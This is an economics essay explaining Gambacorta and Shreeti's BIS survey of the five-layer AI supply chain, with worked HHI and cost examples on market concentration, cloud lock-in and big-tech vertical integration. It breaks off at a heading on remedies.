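# Gambacorta and Shreeti on the AI supply chain and market concentration

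## The paper, its five layers and the economics behind them

The AI supply chain is the set of linked markets behind an AI product, from the chips it runs on to the application people use. In several of these markets, a few companies hold most of the market share. On 18 March 2025 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published a survey by Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti, *The AI supply chain*. It splits the chain into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. For each layer, it describes the suppliers and the economic forces that have let a few of them grow so large.

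The BIS, in Basel, belongs to the world's central banks and serves them as a bank, a meeting place and a research institute. Central bankers follow the AI market partly because its largest firms are now large enough to affect whole economies. According to *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), these firms accounted for 21% of capital spending in 2024 by listed US companies outside finance and real estate trusts. Banks and insurers also increasingly rely on the same few AI suppliers, so trouble at one supplier could affect many of them at once.

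Gambacorta heads the BIS's emerging markets unit and used to run its work on innovation and the digital economy. Shreeti works on industrial organisation, which studies how firms compete and what shapes markets. Both are staff economists, writing in their own names rather than the bank's.

Gambacorta and Shreeti's paper is descriptive. They gather existing estimates from company releases, newspapers, competition authorities and academic work, and interpret them using economic theory. The market shares they report are therefore only as reliable as the press reports or market research behind them, and they do not test statistically why a given market became concentrated. Shreeti later helped build the kind of data such a test would need. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) sorts 1,246 AI producers, each worth more than $500 million, in 32 economies into the same five layers.

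The paper exists in several versions. The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, issued Gambacorta and Shreeti's *The AI Supply Chain* (2025) as a discussion paper in April. Their shorter column, *Big techs’ AI empire*, appeared on VoxEU, CEPR's website for policy research, and World Commerce Review (2025) reprinted it in May. In July, SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, published their *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (2025), a policy brief that condenses the argument to four pages. The *Leonardo Gambacorta* author page on RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, also lists a journal version in the *Review of Network Economics*. The economist Timothy Taylor reprinted long passages of the original, layer by layer, on the blog Conversable Economist. This account is based on those passages, the column and the brief.

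### From a chatbot's answer back to the chip

When a bank clerk asks ChatGPT to summarise a contract, the page where the clerk types belongs to the application layer, the only one of the five layers that most people see. Suppliers in this layer serve final users, such as the clerk or a programmer using GitHub Copilot, an assistant for writing code.

The page relies on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Its developer trains it once, at great expense, and then runs it for every question, which is called inference. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it. An application maker without its own model pays a developer for access or downloads an openly released model such as Meta's Llama.

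The training data layer supplies model developers with text, images, audio and video, some from the public web and some from private collections. Gambacorta and Shreeti also include firms that label data and firms that collect human ratings of a model's answers for use in further training. Much of the data is never bought or sold, because Google, Meta and Microsoft can train models on material from their own services. This makes it hard to measure the size of the layer or any firm's share of it.

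The clerk's question travels to a data centre, where cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing power and storage, a service known as infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS). Model developers use this service to train and run their models, and application makers use it for their own software.

The chips sit inside the data centre. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia and others first designed them for video games. Chip companies sell them mainly to cloud providers and to model developers that build their own data centres. Nvidia's GPUs come with CUDA, a software platform that makes them easier to program and works only on Nvidia's chips.

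As Frost and colleagues describe it, computing power, cloud infrastructure and data all flow into the model. Drawing the five layers as a stack can be misleading because it implies that each layer feeds the next, and cloud providers do not produce training data. The effect of a failure depends on which input is lost. Losing a data source harms the next model but leaves the current one running, whereas a cloud outage stops the current model from answering users.

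Other researchers divide the chain differently. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025), in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, complain that scholars have no agreed definition of the term, and propose four connected spheres instead of five layers. Economists at the OECD also include broadband networks and the power and cooling systems of data centres. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the chain furthest upstream, to refined minerals such as gallium, and splits chip production into design software, memory, packaging, lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon) and fabrication. The BIS paper's hardware layer is coarse by comparison. GPU market shares cover the companies that sell finished chips but leave out the suppliers those companies depend on.

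### Why a few firms can end up with most of a market

Training a model costs a great deal before the first customer arrives, and serving one more customer costs little. Economists write this as

average cost = F/q + c

where F is the fixed cost, q the number of users and c the cost of serving each one. In their column Gambacorta and Shreeti put the cost of training a foundation model at often more than $100 million. As an illustration, take a model that costs exactly that to train and $2 a user to serve. With 1 million users the average cost is $102 each, and with 100 million it is $3. A fall in unit cost as output grows is what economists mean by economies of scale.

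On the same numbers, an established firm that charges $10 and has 100 million users earns $700 million after costs. An entrant with the same technology has to match that price, which leaves $8 a user towards its fixed cost, so it needs 12.5 million users to break even. But the advantage of size shrinks as a firm grows. Going from 100 million users to 200 million lowers the average cost only from $3 to $2.50, so a large market can support several firms of efficient size. How many depends on how F compares with total demand, and also on c. If each user cost $50 to serve, the average cost would be $150 with 1 million users and $51 with 100 million, a far smaller gap in proportion than between $102 and $3.

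F and c both change over time. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* summarises research estimating that the cost of training the most advanced models doubles every six months. At that pace, the $100 million in the example would become $1.6 billion after two years, and the entrant would need 200 million users to break even instead of 12.5 million. Gambacorta and Shreeti point to falling costs, citing reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model for much less than OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost. Both can be true, because the cost of reaching the frontier can rise while the cost of matching last year's frontier falls. A newcomer's prospects therefore depend on whether its customers want a frontier model or one that matches last year's best.

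The answer to that question determines whether a market is contestable, meaning that new firms can enter it easily enough to restrain the firms already there. In a contestable market, even a company with a very large share has to keep its prices down, because high profits would bring in rivals. The biggest deterrent to entry is money that a failed entrant cannot get back. A company can resell surplus chips, but hardly anyone will buy a model that has fallen behind its competitors. In the brief, Gambacorta and Shreeti call the foundation model layer "more contestable" than hardware or cloud computing because more than 300 models compete in it, but they add that only a few firms produce the leading ones. The number of models shows that firms enter, but it is weak evidence that entrants take enough customers to worry the leaders. Taylor, on Conversable Economist, puts more trust in the pace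 of change, arguing that a firm that looked dominant in early 2025 might not be so a year or two later, whatever governments did, and that policymakers should largely let the process run.

Economies of scale lower a firm's unit costs, whereas network effects make its product more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging service is a plain example, since a lone user would have nobody to message. With AI products the link is less direct. A neighbour's use of ChatGPT does not improve the summary it gives a bank clerk today. The gain has to come indirectly, for instance through programmers. The more of them who write for CUDA, the more ready-made software exists for Nvidia's chips and the more useful the chips become to the next buyer.

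User data are the other route. A company can record how people use its model and train the next version on what it learns, and a better version then draws more users. The strength of this effect depends on how much an extra unit of data adds. In the column, Gambacorta and Shreeti write of "increasing returns to every additional unit of data", but in the July brief they allow that returns may diminish and that the effect varies from one application to another. The later wording is safer. If the ten-millionth conversation adds less to a model than the first did, a rival with a tenth of the data may be only slightly behind.

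Switching costs are the money, time and software rewriting a customer needs to change supplier. A cloud computing customer moves only if the savings it expects exceed the egress fee (the provider's charge for moving data out of its service) plus the cost of migration.

A hypothetical company spends $1 million a year on cloud services. A rival offers the same services for 10% less, which would save the company $300,000 over three years. But switching would cost $330,000, made up of a $50,000 egress fee and $280,000 for rewriting software and retraining staff, so the company stays. Without the egress fee, it would switch. If rewriting and retraining cost $400,000 instead, it would stay even without the fee, so the fee's effect depends on the other switching costs as well as its size. With the original costs, the provider can charge up to $330,000 more than its rival over the three years before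 the company has a financial reason to leave.

Some switching costs follow from the technology, and suppliers create others. Gambacorta and Shreeti cite research by Biglaiser, Crémer and Mantovani which found that the large cloud providers charge egress fees above both the added cost of the transfer and the fees of smaller competitors. This suggests that the fees are strategic rather than a way to recover costs. CUDA is harder to classify because Nvidia keeps it exclusive to its own chips, but programmers also adopted it because it made their work easier, and the years of code they have written for it are now a reason to stay.

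### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Gambacorta and Shreeti mostly report it as the share of the leading firm or of the top three. These figures are easy to grasp but can hide large differences between markets. Three firms with 25% each have the same combined share, 75%, as three firms with 65%, 5% and 5%, but only the second market has a dominant firm.

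The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) separates the two cases. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. If many tiny firms make up the remaining quarter of each market, the index comes to about 1,875 in the first and 4,275 in the second. A monopoly scores the maximum, 100² or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is a little over five for the first market and between two and three for the second.

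Analysts seldom know every firm's share. Akimitsu adds up the squared shares of the named firms and leaves out the rest, which gives a lower bound on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If three firms hold 40%, 30% and 20% and the remaining 10% is unidentified, the bound is 2,900. If a single firm held that 10%, the true figure would be 3,000, so the missing information makes little difference here.

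US authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800, which is equivalent to between five and six firms of equal size. The figure comes from the merger guidelines the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published in December 2023. The 2010 guidelines had set the threshold at 2,500, and the 2023 revision returned it to its earlier level, as Quillian and Nabili (2025) point out in *Considering judicial treatment of the 2023 merger guidelines*. According to The Global Legal Post, the two agencies kept the 2023 guidelines under the second Trump administration. The threshold is a tool for judging mergers, so a company that pushes a market past it by winning customers does not break any rule by doing so.

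A high score also doesn't prove market power, the ability to hold prices well above cost without losing too many customers. Akimitsu relays the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that a firm may have a large share because it is more efficient than its rivals, in which case concentration is a by-product of competition. An analyst therefore needs to know why the share grew, which means examining each market separately for its margins, the entry of new firms and how hard it is for customers to leave.

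The result also depends on how the analyst defines the market. Research that Akimitsu reviews found that US product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014, while local markets became less concentrated. Similarly, the three largest cloud providers hold a bigger share of IaaS than of cloud services as a whole. IaaS is the better market definition for a company that needs to train a model, because online office software, which is also a cloud service, can't replace rented chips.

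## How concentrated each layer is, and why

### Hardware: Nvidia and its suppliers

Nvidia has more than 90% of the GPU market, the largest share that Gambacorta and Shreeti report for any company in any layer. That share alone gives the market an HHI of at least 8,100 (90 squared), four and a half times the US threshold of 1,800. A single rival holding the entire remaining 10% would add only 100 points.

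Akimitsu gives a slightly lower figure for 2025. Analysts estimate that one firm, unnamed but almost certainly Nvidia, has about 86% of the market for AI accelerators, so the index is at least 7,396. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that Nvidia lost customers, because accelerators are a wider category than GPUs and include chips that do only AI work.

Gambacorta and Shreeti attribute Nvidia's lead to an early start and to its CUDA software. Nvidia already made chips for parallel computing when AI developers began to need them, and it built up intellectual property and a reputation before rivals arrived. CUDA then made it harder for rivals to catch up, because a company such as AMD needs chips good enough or cheap enough to justify rewriting software written for CUDA.

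CUDA plausibly helps explain Nvidia's dominance, but Gambacorta and Shreeti have no evidence that separates its effect from that of the quality of the chips. AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several Chinese companies all make AI chips, but Nvidia's share is still close to 90%. Its gross margin of more than 70% is better evidence of market power than its share. At that margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs less than $30 to produce, although the difference also has to pay for research.

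Nvidia's rivals depend on the same manufacturers as Nvidia. According to Akimitsu, the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working accelerator, which gives a concentration index of 8,100. A company with a better chip design than Nvidia's would still need packaging capacity from TSMC. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, so the index for leading-edge lithography is 10,000. Three firms supply all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and the index for that market is 4,174.

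One of the paper's hardware figures looks wrong. Gambacorta and Shreeti write that Nvidia's revenue rose by 405% between 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's annual results show that revenue rose by 126%, from $27.0 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $60.9 billion the following year, and then by 114% to $130.5 billion the year after. Its data centre sales in the quarter ending January 2024 were 409% higher than a year earlier, so the authors may have taken one division's growth for the whole company's.

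### Cloud computing: close to the threshold

The original paper, as Conversable Economist quotes it, gives AWS 31% of the global cloud market, Microsoft Azure 24% and Google Cloud 11%. Those three shares contribute

31² + 24² + 11² = 961 + 576 + 121 = 1,658

to the index, which leaves it 142 points short of the threshold. Whether the market passes 1,800 depends on who holds the other 34%. If many tiny firms do, the index stays at about 1,658. If no other firm is larger than Google, the maximum is about 2,020, with three more firms at 11% and one at 1%. Eight equal firms would bring the index to 1,803, and nine would bring it to 1,786.

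The answer is clearer for IaaS, where the same three companies had nearly 74% of the market in 2023. If they split that share equally, the index is 1,825, the lowest it could be. If they split it in the same proportions as the wider cloud market, the index is about 2,080. In the European Union, AWS and Azure together had an estimated share of over 80% of the cloud market in 2020, which implies an index of at least 3,200.

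High fixed costs explain part of the concentration in cloud computing, since a provider has to build data centres before it can serve anyone. Egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out, add to it. These fees rise with the amount of data, so customers with large training datasets pay the most. At a hypothetical 5 cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs $50,000. A company that leaves its provider pays this once, but a company that stores data with one provider and rents chips from another pays every time it moves the data out. The fees therefore discourage customers from switching providers and from using two at once.

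The large providers also bundle services, often at a discount. Suppose computing and database software cost $100 each separately and $170 together. A customer that moves only its computing to a rival must pay the full $100 for the software, so the rival has to charge less than $70 to win the business. A company that sells only computing may not be able to charge that little, even if it is as efficient as the large provider. But customers who stay pay less, which makes a discount harder to object to than an egress fee.

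Akimitsu's index for cloud infrastructure services in 2025 is 1,410, and the three leaders held 63% of the market. By the second quarter of 2026 they had 67%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS lost three percentage points over the year to the third quarter and Google gained three, while Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. AWS's revenue of $46 billion (*AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, Haranas, 2026) was about 27% of the $168 billion that customers spent that quarter.

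If three percentage points of market share moved from AWS to Google in the paper's original figures, the top three providers' combined share would stay the same, but their contribution to the HHI would fall from 1,658 to 1,556.

### Training data: the value of private collections

Gambacorta and Shreeti consider training data less concentrated than hardware or cloud computing, but expect large firms to gain an advantage. Model developers have relied on public text, and they need other sources as new public text becomes scarcer. Google, Meta and Microsoft can use their users' emails, social media posts and professional profiles, which smaller developers may be unable to buy at any price.

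There are no market shares to test the prediction, but the ranking of models offers some indirect evidence. Anthropic runs no social network or email service, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on 3 December 2026 in a comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Building the leading general model therefore did not require a large stock of private user data. Such data may matter more for products that work with a person's own mail and documents.

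### Foundation models: five ways to count

Gambacorta and Shreeti's own figures for foundation models point in opposite directions. They count over 300 models from 14 firms, but also report that GPT-4 took 69% of worldwide generative AI revenue in 2023. Akimitsu adds measures of usage and of new releases. The index changes with the unit:

| What is counted | Period | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
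| Models on offer, by firm | Early 2025 | Not available | At least 714 |
| Generative AI revenue | 2023 | 69% (GPT-4) | At least 4,761 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, by provider | July 2026 | 19% | About 1,150 |
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | Not available | About 490 |
| Frontier models released, by country | 2025 | 48% (China) | At least 4,040 |

The first figure is what 14 firms would score if each offered the same number of models. Counting models gives a model nobody uses the same weight as GPT-4. Revenue is a better guide to market power because it reflects what customers choose and pay, but the 69% figure is from a year when many of today's products did not exist.

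Akimitsu's usage figure is recent but comes only from OpenRouter, a platform that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Its customers can change models easily, so concentration should be lower among them than among ordinary ChatGPT subscribers, who are not in the data. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66% of activity on the platform in July 2026. That share may be much lower among customers who buy directly from a model's developer.

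Akimitsu's country-level index of about 5,539 for 2026 also needs care, because only 23 frontier models had come out by July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American organisations released 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040.

### Do training costs keep newcomers out?

If training costs blocked entry, newcomers' models would keep falling further behind the leaders'. One way to check is Raschka's count, for each major open-weight model, of the days between its release and the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind.

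By 3 December the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open-weight model, had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model ability, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag has risen and fallen without a clear trend, so open-weight developers have kept pace with the frontier but have not caught up.

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models used to be larger. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four benchmarks on a scale where each era's best result is 100. Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

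Moonshot's progress suggests that a newcomer can compete without the leaders' budgets. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, described the company as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources". Moonshot also put pressure on prices. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on one widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus.

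Part of the saving may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one and so benefits from the leader's spending. Gambacorta and Shreeti cite a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI claimed to have evidence of DeepSeek doing this. Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little to Kimi K3. If DeepSeek did depend on it, its low costs show that catching up is cheap, but not that taking the lead is.

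Some entrants are large companies. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December and was 177 days behind. A company that already owns data centres and has large revenues from other businesses can absorb a failed training run far more easily than a start-up.

On this evidence, training costs delay entry to the model layer but do not prevent it. A customer satisfied with the best model of three or four months ago has alternatives, which limits what the leaders can charge for that level of ability, though they have more freedom in pricing their newest models. This competition may not last. Frost and colleagues cite research on innovative industries in which intense early competition gives way to many exits and a more concentrated market.

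### Applications: one market among many

ChatGPT received 60% of monthly visits to chatbots in 2024, so the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index was at least 3,600. Gambacorta and Shreeti attribute ChatGPT's share to being first to market. They also see a risk that one product will win most of each narrow market for applications.

Visits are a weak measure of that risk. Someone who asks ChatGPT and Gemini the same question adds a visit to each, but may pay for neither and can stop using either the next day. Visit counts also leave out AI inside other products, such as Gemini's answers in Google search results and Copilot in Microsoft's office programs. Chatbots are also only one market in the layer. A coding assistant does not compete with software for reading medical scans, so a single index for all applications would mean little.

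### Does concentration rise upstream?

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises from the user's end of the chain towards the raw inputs, from about 1,150 for model usage to 10,000 for lithography. On this view, public debate focuses on the most competitive part of the chain.

The chipmaking figures support this, but concentration does not rise steadily. Accelerators, at 7,396 or more, are more concentrated than the memory that goes into them. Copper mining, near the upstream end, scores only 1,206, less than cloud computing. The low starting point for models also depends on using OpenRouter data. Using GPT-4's share of 2023 revenue instead would put models above memory.

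Akimitsu's scale also mixes concentration among firms with concentration among countries. Gallium, a metal used in chips, scores 9,804 because China produces about 99% of it, but the score does not show how many Chinese companies compete to sell it. For model releases, the index is at least eight times higher when measured by country instead of by developer.

A high index has different consequences at different points in the chain. Akimitsu expresses the effect of an input's price on the cost of the finished product as

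∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

where C is the product's unit cost, p the input's price and θ the input's share of that cost. If a metal makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price adds only 0.01%. The danger is that the supplier stops selling. Servers are a much larger expense, at about 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre in an estimate Akimitsu cites, so a 10% rise in their price adds about 6%. For the buyers of Nvidia's chips, market power is a matter of price as well as supply.

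Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, measured concentration using relationships between organisations instead of sales. They began with 36 model developers, searched Google month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract deals, investments and partnerships from over 13,000 documents. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organisations. The team checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed every detail in 45; they could not check the sources for four of the others.

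Another comparison of three AI inputs found computing and hardware the most concentrated, with a concentration index of 540 on the usual scale of up to 10,000, followed by models at 360 and data at 260. The order agrees with Gambacorta and Shreeti's account, but the levels are far lower. The hardware figure is one-fifteenth of the minimum index implied by Nvidia's share of GPUs alone.

The method explains much of the difference. The network includes buyers as well as sellers, and it gives Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic the same weight as a start-up's small software contract. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by revenue would probably give higher figures. Their low figure for data has a further weakness, because the network records only links between companies and so misses cases such as Google training a model on its own users' data.

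Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, but not all their measures show this. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all participants are equal) to 1 (one has everything), has risen since late 2023, as has the share of relationships held by the top 10% of organisations. But the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same HHI has also trended upwards, which means that concentration as measured by the HHI has trended downwards.

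A market's Gini coefficient can rise while its HHI falls if many small firms enter. Four firms with 25% each give a Gini coefficient of 0 and an HHI of 2,500. If 96 small firms then enter and split 20% of the market equally, leaving the original four with 20% each, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.76 and the HHI falls to about 1,600. Market shares are now more unequal, but each of the largest firms has a smaller share than before. The trends that Cen and colleagues report fit this pattern better than one in which the leading firms gain share.

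## Large technology firms across the layers, and remedies for competition

The largest technology firms work in several layers of the AI supply chain, which market shares for a single layer don't show. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing power, train models and sell applications. Economists call this vertical integration. Gambacorta and Shreeti argue that these and similar firms, which they call big techs, can use their strength in one layer to expand in the others.

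### How far the largest firms have spread

Frost and colleagues used a language model to classify which of the five layers each of the largest US AI firms sold into, based on the business descriptions in their annual regulatory filings (10-Ks). The average rose from two layers in the early 2000s to three to four now, and some firms sell into all five. The count leaves out anything a company builds only for itself, such as chips for its own data centres, so it understates how integrated these firms are. But part of the rise comes from the addition of a new layer, because foundation models did not exist in the early 2000s.

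Frost and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort investment deals by the target company's business. In the most recent period, ten large US technology firms made nearly 70% of the deals in AI models, 33% in applications, 32% in infrastructure, about 30% in data tools and 15% in computing hardware. These percentages cover only deals by AI producers, which excludes venture capital funds, and they count a small stake the same as a takeover.

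Gambacorta and Shreeti, citing the *Financial Times*, report that in 2023 big techs supplied 33% of the capital raised by AI firms and 67% of the capital raised by generative AI firms. Because these shares measure money rather than the number of deals, a few very large investments can dominate them in a single year. An investor with a minority stake also does not necessarily control the company.

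By the end of 2025, large technology firms made up 30–40% of stock market value in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and about 10% in China. These figures cover each firm's entire business, so they include Apple's phones as well as its AI. In 2024, the large American firms accounted for 21% of capital spending and 11% of revenue, so they invested about twice as much per dollar of sales as the average listed company outside finance.

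### The cloud-model-data loop

Gambacorta and Shreeti's main argument about integration is that it can create a "cloud-model-data loop", in which control of computing leads to better models, better models attract more use, which generates data, and the data improve the next models.

Cloud providers have an advantage in building models partly because computing can cost them less. The BIS paper, as Conversable Economist quotes it, puts AWS's profit margin in the European Union at 30%. At that margin, computing that a start-up rents for $100 million costs Amazon $70 million. But if chips are scarce, Amazon gives up $100 million in rent by using them itself, so its real saving is much smaller. Its advantage then is that it can give its own researchers access to the chips first.

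Most start-ups have to rent computing power from large technology firms. SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race* examined the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups and found that ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for infrastructure. Anthropic also rents, but has still built the leading model.

How much user data a model generates depends on how it is distributed. Gemini in Google's search results and Copilot in Microsoft's office programs reach people who did not seek out a chatbot. Google and Microsoft can train on these people's activity only if their terms of use allow it, which is why Gambacorta and Shreeti draw attention to changes in those terms. They report that Google changed its terms to permit AI training on data from Google Docs and Google Maps.

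Gambacorta and Shreeti say the extra data keep the loop going only if they improve the next model enough, which depends on the quality of the private data, the strength of network effects and the return to each additional unit of data. Quality matters because even a large collection may not suit the product. Map data, for example, will not do much for a coding assistant. Private collections also become more valuable as publishers close off public text. According to an estimate cited in Economic Policy, 79% of major US news sites block OpenAI's data-collecting software.

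A simple model shows how the other two conditions interact. Let r be the leader's stock of data divided by its rival's. Suppose that r times the data makes a model rᵃ times as good, and that a model q times as good attracts qᵇ times the use, and therefore qᵇ times the new data. If each round of training uses the data from the round before, the leader's advantage in the next round is

r′ = rᵃᵇ

When returns to data diminish, a is below 1. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, a leader that starts with 16 times its rival's data has its advantage reduced to 4, then 2, then about 1.4 with successive turns of the loop. With increasing returns, say a = 1.5 and the same b, the advantage grows from 16 to 64 and then to 512. Gambacorta and Shreeti's column describes increasing returns, while their later brief allows for diminishing returns.

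Network effects can restore the loop by raising b, because users then choose the leader for reasons beyond the quality of its model. If a is 0.5 but b is 3, ab is again 1.5 and the advantage grows as fast as before. A high b seems unlikely for chatbots, because one person's use adds little to the chatbot's value for others.

A leader with better computing can stay ahead even when the loop fades. Suppose that computing makes its model 1.5 times as good in every round, with a = 0.5 and b = 1. Its leads in data and quality then both settle at a ratio of 2.25 instead of disappearing. Diminishing returns stop the lead from growing without limit, but the data still enlarge an advantage that began with computing. Gambacorta and Shreeti do not estimate a or b, so the loop is plausible, but its size cannot be determined from their evidence.

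### Exclusive deals that did not stay exclusive

A start-up that can buy computing from only one company cannot threaten to switch suppliers. In their July 2025 brief, Gambacorta and Shreeti write that Microsoft requires OpenAI to rely exclusively on Azure and that Amazon's investment in Anthropic carries a similar condition. The companies' own statements do not support either claim as worded.

In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it no longer had exclusivity over OpenAI's new computing capacity (Microsoft, 2025). It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going to another supplier. Microsoft had also approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, remained exclusive to Azure.

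In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI then reached a $50 billion agreement with Amazon in February 2026, Windows Central reports. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, it can serve all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to its technology is no longer exclusive. Azure is still OpenAI's primary cloud and normally gets its products first. Microsoft also kept a 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, and will receive a capped share of its revenue until 2030.

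Amazon's terms were looser from the start. When Amazon announced its second $4 billion investment in Anthropic, it called AWS the start-up's "primary" cloud provider and training partner. Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips for its future models, though, and AWS customers got early access to a service for adapting new Claude models to their own data. By April 2026, Anthropic was selling Claude through all three large clouds.

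These terms weaken the argument from exclusivity, but long purchase commitments can bind a developer almost as tightly as an exclusive contract. Before its planned IPO, Anthropic disclosed that it must pay three cloud providers at least $276.2 billion, even for capacity it never uses. Of this, $121.3 billion goes to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that payment is due only as the providers deliver.

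If a developer has promised a cloud provider $100 million regardless of use, and a smaller provider offers to do the same work for $60 million, accepting the offer would bring the developer's total bill to $160 million. The smaller provider therefore cannot win that work at any price above zero until the commitment ends. Anthropic can shift work among Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but a fourth supplier can compete only for the computing Anthropic needs beyond its commitments to those three.

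Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has no similar hold on its own customers, who can leave at any time. If demand fell, Anthropic would still owe the cloud providers their money. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans data centres of its own, which would reduce its reliance on those providers.

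Investment also gives the big techs influence. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon has capped its stake in Anthropic at 12%, but that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* argues that large technology firms use such investments to steer start-ups' research without buying them. But the investors also depend on the start-ups. Fortune (2026) put the paper value of Amazon's holding at about $74 billion, so Amazon has a strong reason to want Anthropic to succeed, even against Amazon's own models.

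### What integration could cost and what it could save

Gambacorta and Shreeti list the usual dangers of limited competition: higher prices, less choice, lower wages and less innovation. Wages can be lower because fewer employers compete to hire engineers with specialised skills. Gambacorta and Shreeti base their argument on how concentrated markets generally behave and do not measure any of these harms in AI.

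Gambacorta and Shreeti think control over the direction of innovation may matter even more. A firm funds the research that pays it best, which may not be the research that benefits society most. Suppose a small model that ran on an ordinary laptop would save users a lot of money. A company that profits from renting out data centres would have little reason to develop it, and if a few such companies fund most of the research, the model may never be developed.

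Integration also gives a cloud provider a motive to harm the model developers it supplies. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns that whoever controls computing can determine whose models compete. Refusing to supply a rival developer is profitable only if the provider's own model gains more profit than the provider loses in chip rentals. For example, a provider might earn $40 million a year in profit from renting chips to a rival. Refusal would be profitable if it drove customers worth $60 million in profit to the provider's own model. If the rival could move to another cloud, the provider would lose the $40 million and gain nothing.

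Competition among the three large cloud providers protects developers, at least from being refused service outright. All three sell Claude, although Amazon and Google have competing models. It is harder to rule out subtler tactics. A provider could give its own researchers the newest chips first or charge a rival slightly more, and Brookings notes that outsiders would struggle to detect either tactic.

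The first argument for integration is that it can lower prices. Suppose 100 people would use a service if it were free, and each extra dollar on the price loses one of them. Each user requires $20 of computing. A monopolist that owns both the computing and the application earns most by charging $60. If separate monopolists sell the computing and the application, the first charges the second $60 per user, and the second adds its own margin and charges users $80. Integration would therefore lower the price by $20 and raise the combined profit from $1,200 to $1,600.

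With full competition at either stage, though, separate firms would also charge $60, so the efficiency argument is strongest where both stages are already concentrated. Integration can also bring competition to a concentrated layer. For example, Anthropic uses over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Nvidia might otherwise have made those sales.

Frost and colleagues describe the competition among large technology firms as fierce. Policy Circle's *US Big Tech's AI race is becoming a race for monopoly* puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at about $170 billion in the second quarter of 2026. One would expect firms afraid of falling behind to spend on that scale, but their spending also raises the sum a newcomer needs to compete with them. Frost and colleagues cite research suggesting that tighter control over the inputs to AI may eventually restrict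 entry.

Timothy Taylor also argues against intervening in the market because policymakers can know only so much. He says that firms and users are still learning which strategies work, and that governments hear mostly from people with complaints because those who benefit are too busy building and using AI to lobby. The end of Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI fits his view, since the two companies renegotiated it themselves in little more than a year. But OpenAI could bargain because every cloud provider wanted its business, and a small developer doesn't have that leverage.

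### Which remedy acts on which force

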